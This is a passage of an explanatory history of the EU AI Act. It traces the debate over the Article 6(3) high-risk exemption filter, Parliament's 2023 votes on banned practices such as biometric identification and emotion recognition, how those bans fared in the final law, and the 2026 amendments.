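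Critics thought the condition would let companies exempt their own systems. On 7 September 2023 BEUC, the European consumer organisation, joined Access Now, European Digital Rights and 115 other groups in publishing *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act* (2023). They blamed lobbying by "Big Tech and other industry players" for the change and asked legislators to restore the Commission's wording. They predicted that the change would create legal uncertainty, that countries would interpret it differently, that authorities would lack the resources to check companies' assessments, and that unscrupulous developers would gain an advantage over those that followed the rules.

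The statement was directed at both Parliament and the Council, but its main complaint, that a company could "unilaterally decide" whether the law applied to it, fits the Council's version better. Parliament's version required the company to notify an authority, as the signatories acknowledged in a footnote. Their point about resources is a more serious problem for Parliament's version. An authority with few staff and hundreds of notifications would miss many deadlines, and each missed deadline would leave an unexamined exemption in place.

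An exemption would also remove duties from the organisations using the system. Statewatch's *Civil society calls on legislators* linked the filter to the fundamental rights impact assessment, which applied only to high-risk systems. If Birch decided that its tool was harmless, the employers that bought it would not have to carry out this assessment, even though they might use the tool in ways Birch had not considered.

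In October 2023, Parliament's legal office criticised the exemptions then under discussion, according to Digital Watch's *EU's AI Act*. Press coverage treated this as a legal opinion, but when Alexander Schmalenberger requested the document, Parliament replied that no formal opinion existed. *The EU Parliament's legal office opinion on high-risk classification 'filters'* (Schmalenberger, 2023) describes the exchange, which identified an informal paper of 13 October on Articles 6 and 7 and Annex III. By then the negotiators were working on a different filter from the one in the April deal, so the lawyers' criticism does not necessarily apply to Parliament's original test.

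### From two filters to Article 6(3)

The Council's December 2022 filter was based mainly on a system's role in a decision, and exempted a listed system if its output was "purely accessory" to the decision or action concerned. Parliament instead considered the harm the system could do.

The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note of 25 September, set out a compromise from the Council presidency. Listed systems would be high-risk by default, but a provider could exempt its own system by applying three criteria. The provider would have to document its reasoning and register the system in a database, and authorities could make random checks. The compromise dropped advance notification and the three-month review. According to the presidency, the remaining disagreement was that Parliament wanted looser criteria, which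 would give providers more freedom.

Talks on 2 and 3 October were inconclusive, according to a later note from the presidency of the Council of the European Union. After the lawyers' criticism, the leading MEPs revised the exemptions but kept the approach. They specified that systems that profile people would always be high-risk, and that authorities could fine providers for misclassification. By 25 October the negotiators had agreed on four grounds for exemption, according to Morgan Lewis' *European Trilogue Session on EU AI Act Concludes with Questions Remaining* (2023). The law firm noted that it was still unclear how much proof a provider would need.

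Article 6(3) of the final law combines both ideas. A listed system is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it does not materially influence a decision. It must also meet at least one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed
- it detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human review
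- it does preparatory work for an assessment

Birch's ranking version evaluates applicants from their personal data, which is profiling, so it cannot be exempt. The filing version probably performs a narrow procedural task, which would exempt it. These conditions are easier to apply than Parliament's five factors. Birch now documents its own assessment and registers the tool, without having to wait for an authority or risk a fine for starting early.

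The final list kept systems that influence voters but dropped social media recommender systems. The impact assessment now applies mainly to public bodies, private providers of public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. A private employer using Birch's tool would generally not have to do one. The final text also drops the duty to log energy use.

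It was still unclear which systems counted as high-risk long after the negotiations ended. The Commission was due to publish guidelines by 2 February 2026, but Bollard, King and colleagues (2026), in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, report that a draft appeared only in May. Both civil society and business groups criticised the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe warned that several examples in the draft could lead to inconsistent application, according to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission’s draft guidance*. Business groups told MLex that the guidelines left legal uncertainties, and they feared that more systems would count as high-risk.

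Legislators meanwhile postponed the high-risk rules. Parliament approved the amendments on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (McGinley, 2026, *EU Parliament Approves Amendments To The AI Act*). The resulting regulation, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Union, 2026), entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules were due to apply. The rules for Annex III systems now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028. The regulation also widens the exception for sensitive data, so deployers, and providers of systems that are not high-risk, may now use such data to correct bias under the same safeguards.

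The Commission wanted to abolish registration for providers that claim an exemption under Article 6(3). Parliament and the Council kept the requirement but shortened the form, so providers no longer have to state the system's status or attach a copy of any certificate. An authority can still use the register to find and check exempted systems, but it has no three-month deadline for doing so.

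## Banned practices and the votes of 11 May and 14 June 2023

Article 5 of the AI Act lists the uses of AI that are illegal whatever safeguards a company offers. The Commission's version banned four practices, namely subliminal manipulation, exploiting vulnerable groups, social scoring by public authorities and live facial recognition by the police. Parliament widened all four bans and added five more. A company that breaks these bans could be fined up to 7% of its annual turnover, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position and confirm ban on remote biometric*, compared with 2% for breaching the foundation model duties.

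Euractiv's report on the April deal covers manipulation, predictive policing, emotion recognition and biometric identification. It does not mention biometric categorisation or the scraping of facial images, although drafts from early 2023 already included the scraping ban. Table.Media reported after the June vote that the plenary had made no changes to the committee text of 11 May, so both bans must have been in that text. The exact wording of all nine bans is in Amendments 215 to 231 of the European Parliament's text of 14 June.

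### Manipulation and social scoring

The Commission wanted to ban subliminal techniques, which influence people without their noticing, if they distorted behaviour in a way likely to cause physical or psychological harm. Parliament added "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", which people may well notice. It also raised the threshold for a ban, requiring that the technique appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, lead to a decision the person would not otherwise have made, and cause or be likely to cause significant harm.

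Euractiv reported that MEPs argued about the word "purposefully" because intent can be hard to prove. They kept it to avoid making the ban too broad. But the same clause covers techniques whose objective or effect is to distort behaviour, and a recital adds that the harm need not be intended. If a shopping app shows false countdown timers, its designers chose to deceive, so the ban could apply even if they never meant to push anyone into debt. If the app's algorithm instead finds by trial and error which messages make compulsive buyers spend the most, the company can argue that nobody set out to manipulate them.

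The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities might still protect compulsive buyers. The Commission had limited that ban to groups vulnerable because of their age or a disability. Parliament extended it to individuals, and to vulnerabilities that come from personality traits or a person's social or economic situation.

The Commission proposed banning only public authorities from social scoring, or rating people's trustworthiness. Parliament, like the Council, extended the ban to companies. A score would be illegal only if it led to bad treatment in an unrelated context, or to treatment out of proportion to the behaviour. A bank could refuse a loan because of missed repayments, but a landlord who rejected tenants because of a score based on their social media posts would probably break the law.

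### Sorting people, predicting offences and reading emotions

Parliament banned biometric systems that sort people by sensitive or protected characteristics, or by guesses about those characteristics. A recital lists characteristics including gender, ethnic origin, migration status, political orientation, sexual orientation, religion and disability. The ban applied to companies as well as the police, so it would have covered an advertising screen that chose adverts by guessing the gender of passers-by. The only exemption was for approved therapies with informed consent.

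Parliament's ban on predicting who will offend covered tools that relied on profiling, personality traits, a person's location or past criminal behaviour. The negotiators then extended the ban from crimes to administrative offences. Euractiv attributed this to the Dutch child benefit scandal, in which a flawed algorithm led to false fraud accusations against thousands of families. In the plenary debate of 13 June, recorded in the European Parliament's *Législation sur l’intelligence artificielle (débat)* (2023), the Dutch shadow rapporteur Kim van Sparrentak asked whether computers should use people's addresses, sports clubs and parents' jobs to decide who is a fraudster.

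The scope of this ban is unclear. The recital refers to law enforcement authorities and those acting for them, but the article does not limit the ban to these users. Read literally, the article might have stopped a bank from screening its customers for fraud. MEPs are very unlikely to have wanted this, since they had just removed systems for detecting financial fraud from the high-risk list.

The ban on scraping covers AI systems that build or expand facial recognition databases through the "untargeted" collection of images from the internet or CCTV. Collecting photographs of one suspect would remain legal.

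MEPs banned emotion recognition in law enforcement, border management, the workplace and education. The adopted text does not include health, which Mangin had listed. MEPs doubted the science behind these systems. They pointed out that people express the same emotion in different ways, that one expression can go with several emotions, and that its meaning varies with context and culture. These objections apply equally to shops that analyse customers' faces, a use Parliament did not ban. MEPs justified limiting the ban to the four settings by citing the greater risk of abuse there.

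### Biometric identification and the trade behind it

The Commission's ban on live remote biometric identification applied only to police use in publicly accessible spaces, with three exceptions. The police could use it to search for particular victims of crime, including missing children, to try to prevent a terrorist attack or another specific and imminent threat to life, and to look for suspects in serious crimes with a maximum sentence of at least three years. A judge or an independent authority would have to approve each use, though in an emergency the police could seek approval afterwards. Each country could decide whether to allow any of these uses.

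Parliament deleted the exceptions and the rules for applying them. It also banned everyone else, including private companies, from using live identification in such places.

For recordings, Parliament proposed a ban with one exception. The police could search footage of public spaces for a person if this was strictly necessary in connection with a specific serious crime that had already happened. They would need "pre-judicial authorisation", presumably meaning a judge's approval in advance. The crime had to be among those in Article 83(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which include terrorism, human trafficking and organised crime but not murder as such, so on a strict reading the exception would not have covered an ordinary murder.

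The EPP, which has a strong law enforcement wing, had accepted this limit on recordings in return for dropping the proposed monitoring ban. Until then, Euractiv reported, the ban on biometric identification had applied only to live use. Negotiators had first discussed the monitoring ban, which would have covered software that scans everybody's messages, only about two weeks before the deal. Dropping the monitoring ban did not make such scanning legal, because Parliament's text left the EU's existing rules on confidential communications in force.

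The exception that lets the police use recordings dates from the April deal. Euractiv described it in its report of that deal, and it was also in the text that the committees adopted on 11 May, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs ready to negotiate on artificial intelligence framework with EU Council*. Agence Europe's later article *On eve of European Parliament vote on ‘AI Act’, EPP lobbying* wrongly states that the EPP obtained the exception after losing a vote in committee on 11 May.

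### The arguments over police exceptions

In the June debate, the EPP's speakers wanted to restore the Commission's exceptions for live identification. Jeroen Lenaers said that 76% of abducted children who do not survive die within three hours. He argued that MEPs should discuss how AI can protect people as well as how to protect people from AI. Geoffroy Didier accused the left of putting ideology before security. Javier Zarzalejos complained that opponents kept bringing up China to silence the debate, and said the proposal was for specific exceptions under the European rule of law. Some of their colleagues stressed that a court would have to approve each use. Andrus Ansip, a liberal, added in writing that nobody in Europe would develop a technology they were not allowed to use.

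Patrick Breyer of the Greens replied that the exceptions would become routine. He argued that courts are looking for thousands of people at any time, so the police would always have a legal reason to keep the cameras running, and that a camera has to scan everybody to find one wanted person. Marcel Kolaja, also a Green, asked colleagues to imagine the worst politician in their country in control of such a system. Rob Rooken, a shadow rapporteur for the conservative ECR, expected the list of permitted targets to grow from terrorists and missing children to other suspects.

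Opponents also doubted that the technology worked. Breyer put the share of false accusations at up to 99%. Even a fairly accurate system can produce such a figure when it searches a large crowd for very few people. Suppose cameras scan 100,000 people in a day, one of whom is wanted, and wrongly flag one innocent person in a thousand. The police will get about 100 false alarms and at most one correct match. The harm depends on whether officers check each match before they stop anyone.

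Petar Vitanov of the S&D described a Pentagon project in which eight soldiers evaded an AI system by somersaulting, hiding under boxes and dressing as a tree. He concluded that criminals would find ways to hide while innocent people suffered. His example is weaker than Breyer's point about crowds because the system was meant to detect people, not recognise faces.

Neither side offered much evidence about results. Lenaers showed that speed matters when a child disappears, but not that live facial recognition finds children in time. Breyer said, without giving a source, that biometric mass surveillance had never found a single terrorist. Benifei argued that the existing text already allowed the police to act "when the worst happens", because they could search recordings with a judge's approval. The text did allow this for some crimes already committed, but that would not help the police stop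 an attack, or find a lost child when nobody had committed a crime.

### The committee vote of 11 May

The two lead committees adopted the whole text on 11 May by a large majority. Agence Europe reported 84 votes in favour, 7 against and 12 abstentions. The official record, the European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2023), lists only 83 names in favour, and the committees' report to the plenary, published by the European Parliament (2023), gives the same number. By group, the votes were:

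| Group | For | Against | Abstained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EPP | 26 | 2 | 1 |
| S&D | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| Renew Europe | 14 | 0 | 3 |
| Greens/EFA | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| ECR | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| ID | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| The Left | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| No group | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 83 | 7 | 12 |

Both of The Left's shadow rapporteurs, Cornelia Ernst and Kateřina Konečná, voted against. In the June debate, Ernst called for a complete ban on facial recognition, including its use on recordings. Konečná objected that AI used for hiring or dismissing workers would no longer automatically count as high-risk. ID, the other group whose members had not signed the April letter, split almost evenly.

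The committees voted separately on biometric identification. The co-rapporteurs had expected a close result, but the ban won by 58 votes to 10, with 36 abstentions, according to Agence Europe. These figures cannot be checked against the official record, which covers only the final vote. They total 104, two more than the number of members who took part in the final vote, so two members may have left early or the figures may contain a small error. The EPP had 29 members in the final vote. If about as many took part in the biometrics vote, most of them cannot have voted against the ban, and many probably abstained.

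### The EPP's amendments and the plenary vote

The EPP tried again in the plenary, tabling several amendments that would have allowed live identification in much the same three cases as the Commission's proposal: missing people, terrorist threats and suspects in serious crimes. The deadline for amendments was 7 June, according to Agence Europe's *Political groups divided on remote biometric identification ahead of European Parliament vote*. Agence Europe reported that the EPP's move surprised other MEPs, since the groups had already agreed on the use of recordings.

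Other groups accused the EPP of breaking its word. Clare Daly of The Left said it should be ashamed of "reneging on the hard hours of negotiation at committee". Sergey Lagodinsky, a shadow rapporteur for the Greens, asked the EPP's Andreas Schwab whether he thought it was acceptable to stab his own group's negotiators in the back. *MEPs endorse blanket ban on live facial recognition in public spaces* (Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso, 2023) quotes Benifei after the vote: "It's better to respect pacts. Otherwise, you lose face."

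Schwab denied betraying anyone. He said it had been clear from the start that many MEPs, far beyond his own group, wanted a faster response for missing children and terrorism. He added that the EPP had already asked for separate votes in committee. He mentioned only those two exceptions, although the amendments also covered suspects in serious crimes.

By Euractiv's account of the April deal, the critics were right, because the EPP's exception covered only recordings and these amendments were about live identification. But Konečná told the chamber that she and Ernst, both of The Left, had also tabled several amendments and could not support the text without them. The Left had either never accepted the pledge or broken it too, which makes Daly's complaint less convincing.

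HowTheyVote.eu's *Amendments* (2023) lists separate votes on 14 June on the amendments that removed the Commission's exceptions and on the limits for recordings. The ban on live identification survived by 335 votes to 235, Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso report. The 235 votes against it exceeded the EPP's membership of fewer than 180, so Schwab was right that others shared the group's view. MEPs also rejected, by 327 votes to 233, a recital in which the EPP argued that the benefits, particularly for children's safety, could sometimes outweigh the risks.

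Parliament then adopted its negotiating mandate by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. According to Benifei, quoted by Agence Europe, a very large majority of the EPP supported it. The first trilogue began that evening.

### Reactions and the gap on migration

MEPs voted to ban all live biometric identification in public spaces, but the police could still search recordings under the conditions agreed in April. Greens/EFA nevertheless announced in *Breakthrough for regulating AI and banning discriminatory technologies* (2023) that MEPs had voted to "fully ban biometric mass surveillance" in public spaces.

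Rights groups in the European Digital Rights network were more cautious. In a statement published by EUbusiness (2023), they welcomed the bans and called Parliament's position "in many ways a win for fundamental rights", but complained of gaps, particularly in the protection of migrants.

Some MEPs had tried to close that gap. On the eve of the vote, the liberal Karen Melchior urged colleagues to stop "heartless automated migration decision-making", while Sara Skyttedal of the EPP hoped that proposals to restrict AI in border control would fail. The plenary left the committee text unchanged, so the proposals failed. Migrants did benefit from the bans on emotion recognition at borders and on sorting people by migration status. But Parliament classed tools that forecast migration as high-risk, so authorities could use those that met the requirements.

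### What became of the bans

Parliament's negotiators had to give up much of this list in the trilogues, the last of which took 37 hours. MEPs approved the result on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, according to Agence Europe (2024). The final Article 5 keeps most of the bans in some form:

| Practice | Parliament, June 2023 | Final law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manipulation | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Almost the same |
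| Exploiting vulnerabilities | Includes personality traits | Age, disability, or social or economic situation |
| Social scoring | Banned for authorities and companies | The same |
| Biometric categorisation | Any sensitive or protected characteristic | A shorter list, without gender or disability |
| Predicting offences | Criminal and administrative offences | Criminal offences only, if the prediction is based solely on profiling or personality |
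| Scraping facial images | Banned if untargeted | The same |
| Emotion recognition | Police, borders, work and education | Work and education, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Live identification | Banned for everyone | Banned for the police, with three exceptions |
| Identification from recordings | Banned, with one exception for the police | High-risk, with authorisation for most targeted police searches |

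The EPP lost the vote in June 2023 but got most of what it wanted in the final law. The police may use live identification to look for missing people and certain victims, to prevent terrorist attacks and other threats to life, and to find suspects in listed crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years. As in the Commission's proposal, each country must first allow this in its own law. The April 2023 trade looks worse for the other groups in retrospect, because they gave up the monitoring ban in exchange for a limit on recordings that the trilogues then weakened.

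The extension to administrative offences, which was Parliament's answer to the Dutch scandal, and the ban on emotion recognition at borders were also dropped. The loss of the border ban widened the gap that rights groups had complained about.

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 (Smuha, *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*). The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, well before most of the other rules.

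In 2026, legislators added a ban on AI tools that make sexual or intimate images of people without their consent. The Council of the European Union had wanted one, and Parliament's negotiators included it in a compromise dated 11 March, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs finalise their negotiations on report revising AI Act*. Agence Europe's *Report on revision of Artificial Intelligence Act largely adopted in European Parliament* reported that the two lead committees approved the amendments a week later, including a ban on "nudification" tools, by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions. Negotiators for Parliament and the Council agreed on the whole package on 6 May. The ban became law in July in the same regulation that postponed the high-risk rules.
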